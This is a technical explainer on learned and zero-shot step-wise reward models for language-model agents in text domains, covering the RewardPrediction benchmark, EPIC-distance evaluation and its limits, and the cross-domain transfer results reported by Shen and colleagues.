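# Learned reward models and zero-shot reward estimation for language-model agents in text planning domains

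## What does a reward model do for an agent that plans in text?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions. The model reads a description of the agent's surroundings, writes a command such as "open drawer 6", reads the response and writes another command, until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps. To plan, the agent has to tell a useful next step from a useless one. A reward model helps by scoring how close the agent is to its goal.

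Take the task "put a hot potato in diningtable". It comes from AlfWorld, a text version of a household-robot simulator that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). The agent has a small stock of commands there (*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten, among them go to, take, open, heat and clean), and nobody tells it where the potato is. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, print a successful run with the progress marked at each step:

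| Step | Action | What the agent then reads | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to countertop 3 | there is bread and a potato here | 0.17 |
| 1 | take potato 1 | it now has the potato | 0.33 |
| 2 | go to microwave 1 | the microwave is closed | 0.50 |
| 3 | heat potato 1 | it has heated the potato | 0.67 |
| 4 | go to diningtable 1 | there is a bowl on the table | 0.83 |
| 5 | move potato 1 | the potato is on the table | 1.00 |

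The paired run uses random commands on the same task. Its agent visits a stove burner, opens an empty drawer and an empty cabinet, ends at the toaster, and scores 0.00 at all seven steps.

### Goals, states and rewards

The agent's goal is the instruction it is given. An observation is the text the agent gets after an action, and it usually covers much less than the simulator tracks. AlfWorld stores the full situation, called the hidden state, as a list of facts. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a player at a closed microwave with a mug inside. An agent standing there reads only that the microwave is closed. According to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), what an AlfWorld agent doesn't know is where the objects it needs are.

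A trajectory is the goal followed by the actions the agent took and the observations it received. An outcome reward is a single number for how the whole run ended. A step-wise reward is a number for every step, and Shen and colleagues define its true value as one minus the distance between the current state and a state that fulfils the goal:

$$R(s_t, g) = 1 - \lVert s_t - \phi(g) \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $g$ is the goal, and $\phi$ translates the words of the goal into a state of the world. A reward model can't compute this directly, because it never sees $s_t$. It has to estimate the reward from the record so far:

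$$f(g, o_{0:t}, a_{0:t}) \to \hat{r}_t$$

where $o_{0:t}$ and $a_{0:t}$ are the observations and actions up to step $t$. The history matters. At step 4 in the table, the latest observation mentions a dining table and a bowl. Nothing in it reveals whether the potato is hot, or that the agent is carrying a potato at all. Only the earlier lines settle that.

Some researchers define the reward of a step slightly differently. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) train one of their models to predict the expected outcome, which is the average final result when the agent continues from that step several times. Expected outcome and closeness to the goal usually rise together. But a very good agent that has just walked into the kitchen will nearly always succeed, so its expected outcome is already close to 1 while its closeness to the goal is still near 0. A model trained to predict one of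 these measures may therefore look worse than it is when evaluated against the other.

### Why the final result is too little to go on

AlfWorld's own reward is 1 if the potato ends up hot and on the table, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't distinguish the first five steps of the good run from the random run. If the agent can choose from 20 commands at each step, there are 64 million six-step sequences, and nearly all of them earn 0, including those that go wrong only at the last step.

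Rewards are generally sparse in text games. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) reports that even a player who makes no mistakes typically gets one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps. When Shridhar and colleagues tried to train an AlfWorld agent by rewarding it only for finished tasks, it made almost no progress. They put the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Current language models write valid commands easily, so that obstacle is now smaller, but credit assignment is still a problem because a failed run doesn't show which step was the mistake. *RSPO* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, still names sparse reward as a cause of slow learning.

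An outcome reward can also be finely graded and still come too late. WebShop, a mock online store that Yao, Chen and colleagues described in *WebShop* (2022), pays the agent at the moment of purchase, according to the share of the shopper's conditions that the product meets:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

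The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ cuts the reward if the agent buys the wrong kind of product. A request for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars sets four conditions, so sneakers that meet all of them except colour earn 0.75. Shen and colleagues class this signal as dense, which is accurate in that it gives partial credit, but the agent gets no reward until it clicks "buy".

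A step-wise reward fills the gap but carries some risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Step-wise rewards can also conflict with the outcome, as *RSPO* points out, and the agent then has two competing objectives.

### Choosing with a reward

Developers can use the reward model's score to train the agent, or to choose among the agent's possible actions without changing its weights.

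The most direct use is to rank candidate actions. In Shen and colleagues' version, the language model first shortlists three commands (five in the larger ScienceWorld environment). The system predicts where each command would lead and scores it by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal, minus a penalty for repetition. It then adds the scores to the agent's prompt, and the agent decides. If the agent is holding the cold potato and the shortlist is "go to microwave 1", "go to diningtable 1" and "open drawer 6", the drawer is easy to rule out. The table is harder to rule out because the potato does have to end up there, and a crude scorer might send the agent there before the potato is heated.

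In Best-of-N, the agent produces N complete trajectories, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Xia and colleagues use N = 5. The reward model only needs to judge finished runs correctly, but the method can't fix mistakes partway through a run. If the agent skips the microwave in all five attempts, the selected one still delivers a cold potato. The agent must also be able to try the task several times, which in a real shop could mean making five purchases.

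Step-level beam search uses the reward model earlier, after each action. With Xia and colleagues' settings, the agent samples 25 first actions, the reward model scores the resulting states, and the search keeps the top five. The agent then samples five next actions from each, which makes 25 again, and the process repeats until every remaining run has ended.

Tree search keeps more of the alternatives alive. It treats each state as a node and each action as a branch, and it can go back to a branch that it left earlier. To run one with a language model, as *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) explains, a developer has to settle only how to generate new states and how to evaluate them. The best-first search in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) expands whichever state has the highest score, within a fixed budget. Monte Carlo tree search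 also gives weight to branches that it has hardly tried. It repeats four stages:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, it moves down the tree, at each node taking the child with the highest value of $V(\text{child}) + c\sqrt{\log N(\text{parent}) / (1 + N(\text{child}))}$. $V$ is the average value found so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much exploring is worth.
2. Expansion. At the end of the branch, the language model proposes several next actions.
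3. Simulation. The agent plays on from each new state to find out how well things go.
4. Backpropagation. The results travel back up the branch and update the averages and visit counts.

Say a parent has had 10 visits and $c$ is 1. A child with value 0.5 and 7 visits scores about 1.04, and a child with value 0.4 and 2 visits scores about 1.28, so the search tries the lower-value child next.

A step-wise reward saves the most work in simulation. Shen and colleagues use a second model trained to predict how the environment would respond, and they simulate only one action ahead because errors accumulate in longer simulations. With an outcome reward, nearly every branch of a one-step search would score 0.

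### Five text domains

A domain is a family of tasks that share an environment, an action vocabulary and a style of text. Shen and colleagues use five domains, and what counts as progress differs in each.

AlfWorld has six types of household task. Most involve finding an object, perhaps cleaning, heating or cooling it, and putting it somewhere. The agent makes progress by completing those subgoals in order.

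*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) turns elementary-school science into 30 tasks, such as melting a substance or testing whether a metal fork conducts electricity. An official score from 0 to 1 rises as the agent meets subgoals like turning on the stove. Some subgoals count more than others. In one run, where the agent must find a living thing and carry it to a box, focusing on a baby wolf raises the score from 0.17 to 0.67.

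TextWorld generates text adventures to a user's specifications, often with locks and keys. For example, the player might have to take a key, unlock a safe, open it and take a spoon. The games normally give a reward only for winning. But TextWorld can compute a winning sequence of commands from the player's current position, so it can also measure progress by whether the last command made the remaining sequence shorter or longer.

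In WebShop, an agent searches a catalog of 1.18 million real products, clicks through pages and buys. Progress means getting closer to a product that fits the request, and this is harder to judge than whether a potato has been heated. For example, an agent that pages through three screens of sandals may be getting closer to the right pair or wasting steps.

In BlocksWorld, the agent rearranges coloured blocks into given stacks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them one at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) specifies the task in PDDL, a formal notation for what must be true before an action and what the action changes, and translates the facts into English sentences. Progress is the share of the needed moves the agent has made.

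In BlocksWorld, an agent may have to take a stack apart to make progress. One task starts with red on orange on blue, and the goal is red on blue on orange. Halfway through the eight-move solution, all three blocks lie on the table and none of the requested relations holds, yet the correct reward is 0.50. AlfWorld poses a related difficulty because there is more than one reasonable way to count progress. Shridhar and colleagues also report a partial-credit measure for tasks like the potato one, with three conditions: something is hot, a potato is in the right place, and a hot potato is in the right place. An agent carrying a heated potato to the table meets only one of these conditions, although by the step count tabulated above it is at least two-thirds of the way through the task.

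### What counts as new

Reward models have to work on tasks they were not trained on, and researchers use words like "unseen" and "held-out" for quite different degrees of novelty.

A new instance of a task changes only details, such as the kitchen, or whether the object is a potato or a mug. The 134 tasks in AlfWorld's "unseen" test set are new instances because they take place in rooms absent from training but belong to the same six task types. Wang and colleagues likewise keep certain substances, animals and plants out of ScienceWorld's training set, but include the same tasks with other examples.

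A new task type in the same domain differs more from the training tasks. For example, a model trained only on heat-and-place tasks might get "examine a book under the lamp". The goal has a different structure, but the commands and the phrasing of the observations stay the same. In a new domain, those change too. A model trained on kitchen tasks has to score stacks of blocks or shoe listings, where no observation reports that the agent has heated something.

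A reward model has to be tested in a new domain to show that it transfers across domains. AlfWorld fills in its observations from templates, so a model could do well in new kitchens just by learning that the sentence about heating indicates progress whenever the goal contains the word "hot", with no broader idea of what progress is. New domains also vary in how similar they are to the training domains. Xia and colleagues train on WebShop, AlfWorld and ScienceWorld and hold out whole environments, but they say that one of those held out, the planning environment BabyAI, has similarities with AlfWorld and ScienceWorld.

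### Learned models and training-free estimators

Two families of methods produce the reward. A learned reward model is a language model trained on labelled trajectories to output a reward. A training-free estimator uses an existing language model unchanged. The simplest is an LLM judge, a model prompted with the goal and the trajectory to give a score. Another, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn the text into objects with attributes and compares them with the goal.

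The distinction between learned and zero-shot reward estimation is a little blurry. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives step scores by comparing an agent trained with reinforcement learning against a reference version of the same agent. The agent's training used reward, but there is no separately trained reward model.

A zero-shot method has had no training on the domain in question, but it may have been trained on others, so it is not necessarily training-free. A reward model trained on AlfWorld, for example, is zero-shot on BlocksWorld but not on AlfWorld. Shen and colleagues can therefore list VLWM-critic, a small reward model trained on trajectories from outside their benchmark, as zero-shot. They mark their own single-domain models as not zero-shot, but this is true only for the domain each model was trained on, and not for the other four.

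A training-free estimator's reward estimates are zero-shot in every environment. Its underlying language model may still have been trained on text about these environments, since all five have been public for years. Valmeekam and colleagues had a similar concern about planning when they built their benchmark, that on common-sense tasks it is hard to tell whether a language model is planning or retrieving something it has read.

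## How is the accuracy of a step-by-step reward measured?

To check a step-by-step reward, researchers need recorded runs in which the true progress is known at every step, and a formula for comparing a model's scores with that progress. All the environments except ScienceWorld normally give a reward only at the end of a run. Shen and colleagues therefore made most of the labels in their benchmark, RewardPrediction, by rule, and the choice of rule affects what a good score means.

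### Building the benchmark

RewardPrediction contains 2,454 trajectories in 1,227 pairs. Each pair has one expert trajectory that reaches the goal and one trajectory of random commands that doesn't.

| Domain | Pairs | Source of the expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 336 | 56 tasks of each of the six types, from the training set |
| WebShop | 300 | a sample from 711 successful purchases by people |
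| BlocksWorld | 250 | half of an official set of 500 problems |
| ScienceWorld | 191 | the test set, without tasks that the built-in solver can't reliably finish |
| TextWorld | 150 | newly generated cooking and treasure-hunt games |

The overall score is the plain average of the five domain scores, so TextWorld's 150 pairs count for as much as AlfWorld's 336.

Shen and colleagues add up to three random steps at the start and end of the expert runs, to imitate an agent that wanders before it begins the task or after it has finished. They also discard any random run that repeats a stretch of an expert run, because keeping it would mean labelling accidental progress as failure.

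Within the expert's part of a run, step $t$ of $T$ gets the label $t/T$. The padding steps keep the environment's reward, which is typically 0 before the expert starts and 1 once the task is complete. Steps in the random runs get labels at or near 0. In one ScienceWorld example, the label rises to 0.08 when the random agent opens a door at its fifth step, because the environment gives a small reward for that action.

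For the hot-potato task, the pair looks like this. The last column is a baseline that assumes progress rises steadily with time:

| Step | Expert run | Label | Random run | Label | Steps taken / total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to countertop 3 | 0.17 | go to stoveburner 1 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 1 | take potato 1 | 0.33 | go to cabinet 7 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | go to microwave 1 | 0.50 | go to drawer 6 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
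| 3 | heat potato 1 | 0.67 | open drawer 6 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 4 | go to diningtable 1 | 0.83 | go to cabinet 8 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | move potato 1 | 1.00 | open cabinet 8 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | go to toaster 1 (padding) | 1.00 | go to toaster 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both runs end with the same command and the same observation, that there is nothing on the toaster. The correct score is 1.00 in the expert run and 0.00 in the random run. A predictor that read only the latest line would give both the same score, so it would get at least one wrong.

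### Progress by the clock

The label $t/T$ approximates closeness to the goal. It is exact if the expert wastes no steps and every step covers an equal share of the distance. These conditions roughly hold in BlocksWorld, where every move in an efficient solution is necessary. They hold less well in WebShop, where the experts are people browsing.

One of those shoppers wants a gluten-free packaged meal for under 50 dollars. The shopper searches, opens the page for a chickpea pasta (label 0.40), reads the description (0.60), clicks back to the product page (0.80) and buys (1.00). The same product page gets 0.40 on the first visit and 0.80 on the second, although the store hasn't changed and the shopper is one click from buying both times. The difference is that the shopper now knows the pasta is gluten free. That knowledge arguably deserves credit, but it isn't closeness to the goal under the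 formula that Shen and colleagues start from, where the reward depends only on the goal and the state of the world.

Detours raise a similar problem. In the run where a shopper pages through three more screens of sandals, each click on "next" adds 0.14, and it would add the same amount if the first screen had already shown a suitable pair.

A few labels also contradict each other. One BlocksWorld pair starts with red on orange on blue, and both the expert and the random agent first lift the red block and get the same observation. This step gets 0.13 in the expert's run but 0.00 in the random agent's, because the random agent then puts the block back. No predictor can match both labels when the steps are identical, so none can score perfectly on this pair. The effect is probably small, since it is limited to steps before the two runs diverge.

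### From reward functions to a correlation

The error measure comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to compare a learned reward with the true one without training an agent. The usual test was to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it did. This can make a good reward look bad if the training fails, or a bad one look good if the test is too easy. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

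Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) measures the distance between two rewards. The distance is zero if they would lead to the same best behaviour in every environment. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best behaviour, and neither does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Over a long run, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it.

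EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with a standard version:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards, over some chosen collection of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

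$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

RewardPrediction uses only this last formula, with $\rho$ computed directly between predicted and true rewards. Shen and colleagues take the shortcut from *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), which is about rewards computed from images.

Dropping the standardising step doesn't change the correlation if the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. If $\mu$ is the average of such a reward, then $m(s')$, $m(s)$ and $\bar{m}$ all equal $\mu$, and the terms added to $R$ come to $\gamma\mu - \mu - \gamma\mu = -\mu$. Standardising therefore subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect correlation. The "state" must include the goal and the history so far, because a predictor works from those.

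### A worked example

Take a four-step expert run with true rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a model that predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

1. The averages are 0.625 for the truth and 0.5 for the prediction.
2. The truth differs from its average by −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. The prediction differs from its own by −0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5.
3. Multiplying these differences step by step and adding them up gives 0.35.
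4. The squared differences add up to 0.3125 for the truth and 0.44 for the prediction, so $\rho = 0.35 / \sqrt{0.3125 \times 0.44} \approx 0.944$.
5. The distance is $\sqrt{(1 - 0.944)/2}$, or about 0.168.

Halving every prediction and adding 0.3 gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This also halves the differences from the average, the sum in step 3 and the square root in step 4, so $\rho$ and the distance do not change.

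EPIC distance ignores the scale of a reward, which is useful because the numerical gap between two rewards can be a poor guide to whether they rank behaviour the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking the same, while negating a tiny reward barely changes its values but reverses the ranking. However, a low EPIC distance doesn't show that a model's scores are at the right absolute level. If a rescaled model gives 0.8 to a finished task, an agent that stops only when its score passes 0.9 would never stop, and a benchmark based on EPIC distance would not detect the fault.

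Correlation also depends on even spacing, not just correct order. If a model predicts 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1 for the same run, it has all four steps in the right order, but its distance is 0.33, nearly twice that of the first model, which didn't distinguish step one from step two. For an agent that only needs to know which step is better, the second model is more useful despite its worse score.

This penalty for uneven spacing depends on the labels, which don't all follow one rule. In the successful ScienceWorld run with the baby wolf, the labels follow the environment's score instead of $t/T$. After a large jump when the agent focuses on the wolf, they stay at 0.75 for six steps while the agent picks the wolf up and carries it through the house. Relabelling this run with $t/T$ gives a correlation of 0.89 with the original labels and a distance of 0.23. Both ways of counting progress are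 defensible, but they differ by more than the worked example's model differs from the truth.

The distances themselves are easy to misread because of the square root:

| EPIC distance | Correlation with the true rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.707 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |

Reducing the distance from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the correlation by 0.10, while reducing it from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the correlation by 0.22. A percentage reduction in distance therefore does not equal the same percentage gain in accuracy.

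### Time equals progress

The simplest predictor in the benchmark, which Shen and colleagues call the monotonic baseline, ignores the text. It gives step $t$ of a $T$-step run the score $t/T$, whether or not the agent is making progress. Its EPIC distance is 0.540 overall and ranges from 0.508 in ScienceWorld to 0.589 in BlocksWorld.

This baseline is perfect on an expert run without padding, because the labels were made using $t/T$. Even on the padded potato run, its distance is only 0.08. All of its serious mistakes are on random runs, where its score climbs to 1 while the agent achieves nothing. The baseline is therefore a useful check on whether a method can recognise failure, but not on whether it understands the order of steps in a successful run, since counting steps is enough to score well there.

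It also has an advantage that no agent has in practice, because computing $t/T$ requires knowing the run's length before the run ends.

### Scoring the runs where nothing happens

If every label in a run is 0, the distance is undefined whatever the model predicts, because calculating the correlation requires dividing by zero when the labels don't vary. Half of the trajectories are random, and nearly all of them would have this problem outside ScienceWorld, where random runs can earn a little reward.

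The published scores rule out some ways of dealing with this:

- If the undefined runs were left out, only expert runs would count, and the monotonic baseline would score around 0.1 or 0.2. It scores 0.540.
- If they counted as "no correlation", half of the results would be 0.707, and no method could average below 0.354 in domains such as AlfWorld and TextWorld. Several methods do, and the lowest TextWorld score is 0.177.
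- If they counted as 1, the floor would be 0.5, which is further still from the results.

The published scores for the monotonic baseline fit a single correlation computed over both runs of a pair together. Suppose the runs are long and equally long. The labels are then spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the expert run and are all 0 in the random run, while the baseline rises from 0 to 1 in both. Its correlation with the labels is $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.447, so its distance is about 0.53. The distance is slightly larger for shorter runs, reaching 0.56 for four steps. Padding a four-step solution with two random steps gives 0.48 if they come before it and 0.59 if they come after. All five published scores for the baseline lie between 0.48 and 0.59. Correlating all the runs of a domain at once would give much the same figures, so we can't tell from the scores which method Shen and colleagues used.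 This is an inference from the numbers, and confirming it would require the evaluation code.

If the inference is right, it changes how to read every score in the benchmark. Much of the variation in a pair comes from the gap between the expert run and the random one, and a predictor can get credit for that gap with no sense of individual steps. The following distances come from applying the formula to the labelling rule, assuming pooled pairs. They aren't measured results:

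| Predictor | Long runs of equal length | The potato pair |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic baseline | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1 throughout the expert run, 0 throughout the random run | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0 until halfway through the expert run, then 1; 0 throughout the random run | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The predictor in the middle row distinguishes only a competent agent from an aimless one, not taking the potato from putting it on the table. Still, it scores 0.29 to 0.34, within the range of overall scores for the better methods in the benchmark (0.282 to 0.349). The predictor in the last row is almost as coarse. In the potato kitchen, its output changes only once, from 0 to 1 when the potato gets hot, yet it scores higher than all of those methods.

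The better methods may not work this crudely. The middle predictor is idealised, because it would have to recognise an expert from the first step, and the two BlocksWorld runs that begin with the same move show that this isn't always possible. But the benchmark gives only a single number, and methods with quite different abilities could score near 0.3. One might follow each step of the expert run closely and give the random run too much credit, while another might do the reverse.

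Scoring the expert runs separately would help, although the monotonic baseline would then do almost perfectly. A harder test would need runs in which the agent makes some progress and then stalls or undoes it, so that recognising experts or counting steps would not be enough to score well. Agents often produce such runs when they fail at real tasks. For example, an agent might find a potato, take it to the microwave, and then carry it to the table without heating it.

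### Objections from later work

EPIC's appeal was that it came with a guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is the reward an agent loses by following the learned reward perfectly instead of the true one:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

$\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. $K$ measures how well the test data cover the agents' behaviour. Each transition can be at most $K$ times as frequent in that behaviour as in the data. If an agent makes a transition that is missing from the data, no finite $K$ meets this condition and the limit does not apply.

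RewardPrediction only partly meets that condition. The expert runs cover good behaviour reasonably well, but an agent that follows a faulty reward may reach states that neither an expert nor a random agent would reach, and those are the states where the faults matter. Gleave and colleagues recommend data that cover all realistic transitions, which they collect in their experiments from agents that take random actions. Such coverage is much harder to get from random actions in AlfWorld, where seven random commands may lead only to a few closed cabinets and an empty drawer.

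The limit is also too loose to be informative at the benchmark's overall scores. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent's total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the limit is informative only if $16K\lVert R \rVert_2 D$ is less than 1. $K$ is at least 1, and $\lVert R \rVert_2$, the typical size of the labels in a pair, is about 0.45. The distance $D$ must therefore be below roughly 0.14, which is about half of the lowest overall score in the benchmark.

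Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, also criticize the original guarantee because it covers only agents that behave optimally for one of the two rewards, and most agents don't. When they define worst-case regret more broadly, the EPIC distance provides neither an upper nor a lower limit on it. Their alternative family of measures, STARC, provides both limits, but computing them requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, which EPIC was designed to avoid.

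They also object to how EPIC handles actions with several possible outcomes. A designer can move reward from one outcome to another without changing the average, which gives no agent a reason to act differently, but EPIC counts the two versions as different rewards. This hardly affects the simplified measure in a domain like BlocksWorld, where each move has one possible outcome. Two rewards with the same average could differ there only on transitions that never occur, and a recorded run contains none of those.

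Skalse and colleagues argue that accuracy on a fixed collection of runs holds for runs like those, and that an agent produces different runs once it starts choosing actions to raise its score. Their warning applies fully to the simplified measure, which is only accuracy on a fixed collection.

In one respect, though, the simplified version suits planning better than full EPIC would. The agent that Shen and colleagues test ranks commands by how much each would raise the score, apart from a penalty for repetition. Without discounting, a rise in score is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is pure potential shaping. EPIC's standardising step would turn it into 0 everywhere, whether the estimator is good or useless. That is reasonable for agents that maximise reward over an unlimited future, but it would remove the signal that an agent looking one step ahead relies on.

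Such an agent needs to compare several commands from the same position. A pair of runs can offer this comparison only while the two agents are in the same situation, which is often just the first step. Two steps later, the expert is at the microwave with a potato and the random agent is at a drawer. The potato pair therefore doesn't test whether a model would rate heating the potato above carrying it to the table cold.

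## Does a reward model trained in one domain work in another?

A small reward model trained in only one domain mostly does not work in another. Shen and colleagues trained five reward models, one for each domain in RewardPrediction, and tested each on all five domains. Four of the five were far more accurate in their own domain than in any other. Outside their own domain, the models usually did worse than the monotonic baseline, which only counts steps.

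Shen and colleagues also trained a sixth model on all five domains together. They tested VLWM-critic as well, an existing reward model trained partly on text drawn from instructional videos.

### Training on pairs

All six models start from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues add a layer that outputs a single number, the reward, instead of the usual probability for each possible next token.

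The model's input is a single text containing the goal, followed by the actions and observations so far, with tags around each part. The text can be up to 8,192 tokens long and includes no instructions or description of the environment. The model stores nothing between steps, so to score the moment when the potato gets hot, it has to process the run again from the beginning.

Training doesn't change the original weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a small correction:

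$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. Shen and colleagues set $r$ to 16 and $\alpha$ to 32. If $W$ had 1,500 rows and 1,500 columns, it would contain 2.25 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together would contain 48,000, about 2% as many. Shen and colleagues chose LoRA to reduce computation and to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model already knew. Limiting forgetting matters for transfer because the backbone's general knowledge may be what helps a reward model most in an unfamiliar domain.

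The training data for each domain are 35,000 preference pairs. A pair consists of two trajectories, whole or cut off partway, and the one with the higher true reward counts as the better one. For example, a pair might match the potato run up to the heating step, which has a label of 0.67, with the random run up to the empty drawer, which has a label of 0. The model scores the two texts separately, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

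$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's estimated probability that the better trajectory really is better. Some possible scores for the potato pair show how the loss behaves:

| Score for heating the potato | Score for the empty drawer | Difference | $\sigma$ | Loss |
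|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The strength of the correction is $1 - \sigma$, so it is 0.62 in the first row and 0.05 in the last. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong or can barely tell apart.

### What a ranking loss leaves undetermined

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two trajectories, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. In their main text, Shen and colleagues mention an extra term that keeps the scores centred, which would prevent such shifts, but the formula in their appendix leaves the term out. If both trajectories in a pair always have the same goal, the scores for each goal can even be shifted by a different constant. A score of 2 on a potato task would then not mean the same progress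 as a 2 on a book task. This is harmless when an agent compares ways of doing one task, but a developer who wants to know whether the task is finished would have to calibrate the scores first.

The loss doesn't fix the scale of the scores either. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, so their size depends partly on when training stops.

The spacing between steps is the most serious gap. Labels of 0.33 and 0.67 affect training only through which is larger, and labels of 0.33 and 0.34 would have the same effect. Suppose three models score a four-step run in which true progress is even:

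| Model | Scores for the four steps | Average loss over all six pairs of steps | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.207 | 0 |
| B | 0, 4, 5, 6 | 0.130 | 0.18 |
| A with its scores doubled | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.070 | 0 |

Model B has a lower loss than model A but a larger EPIC distance, because model B's scores are unevenly spaced. A model can therefore improve on its training objective while getting worse on the benchmark.

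The mismatch does little harm when a model stays in its own domain, where most of the distances are between 0.2 and 0.3. In a new domain, it makes a bad score harder to interpret. The model may have put the steps in the wrong order, or in the right order with uneven gaps, which would harm an agent less. Shen and colleagues report no measure based on order alone, such as the share of pairs each model ranks correctly, so their results don't distinguish between these two faults.

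### Five models in five domains

In the results, lower is better, and 0.707 means no correlation with the true rewards. Bold marks each model's own domain.

| Training domain | AlfWorld | TextWorld | ScienceWorld | BlocksWorld | WebShop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | **0.212** | 0.414 | 0.542 | 0.596 | 0.618 | 0.476 |
| TextWorld | 0.523 | **0.203** | 0.658 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.533 |
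| ScienceWorld | 0.506 | 0.580 | **0.305** | 0.706 | 0.661 | 0.552 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.471 | **0.472** | 0.596 | 0.530 |
| WebShop | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.624 | 0.706 | **0.242** | 0.597 |
| All five | **0.178** | **0.177** | **0.283** | **0.489** | **0.285** | 0.282 |
| None (monotonic baseline) | 0.532 | 0.536 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.535 | 0.540 |

For each single-domain model, the "overall" column includes the score from the model's own domain. The AlfWorld model's 0.476 therefore overstates how well it transfers. Its average over the other four domains is worse, at 0.543.

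The models' errors range from 0.203 to 0.472 in the domains they were trained on. Four have errors of about 0.3 or lower, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.81 to 0.92. A small model can learn to estimate progress in a domain when it has enough examples from that domain.

The BlocksWorld model is the exception. Its error is about the same on ScienceWorld (0.471), where it had no training, as on BlocksWorld (0.472). BlocksWorld may be hard for a model of this size, since scoring a half-dismantled stack requires working out how many moves remain. But this model also had the least opportunity to learn, because it processed 32 pairs per weight update and so made only about 3,300 updates. The TextWorld model processed 4 pairs per update and made about 26,000. Both models went through 35,000 pairs three times at the same learning rate.

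The AlfWorld reward model's score on AlfWorld itself may be inflated. Shen and colleagues took their 336 AlfWorld test tasks from the environment's training set, which has 3,553 tasks according to Shridhar and colleagues. They don't describe removing those 336 tasks from the reward model's training data. If they left them in, the model had already seen some of its test tasks, and part of its score could come from memorization.

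In domains the models weren't trained on, their errors range from 0.414 to 0.707 and average 0.600. The model does worse than the monotonic baseline in 16 of the 20 cases, though the baseline has an advantage because it uses each run's length. Four of those 16 differences are under 0.025, which is too small to mean much. But eight are over 0.1, and a model that reads every action and observation shouldn't do that much worse than a baseline that only counts steps.

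Three of the four wins are also small, at less than 0.04. Transfer is hardest to WebShop and BlocksWorld, where no model trained in another domain beats the baseline.

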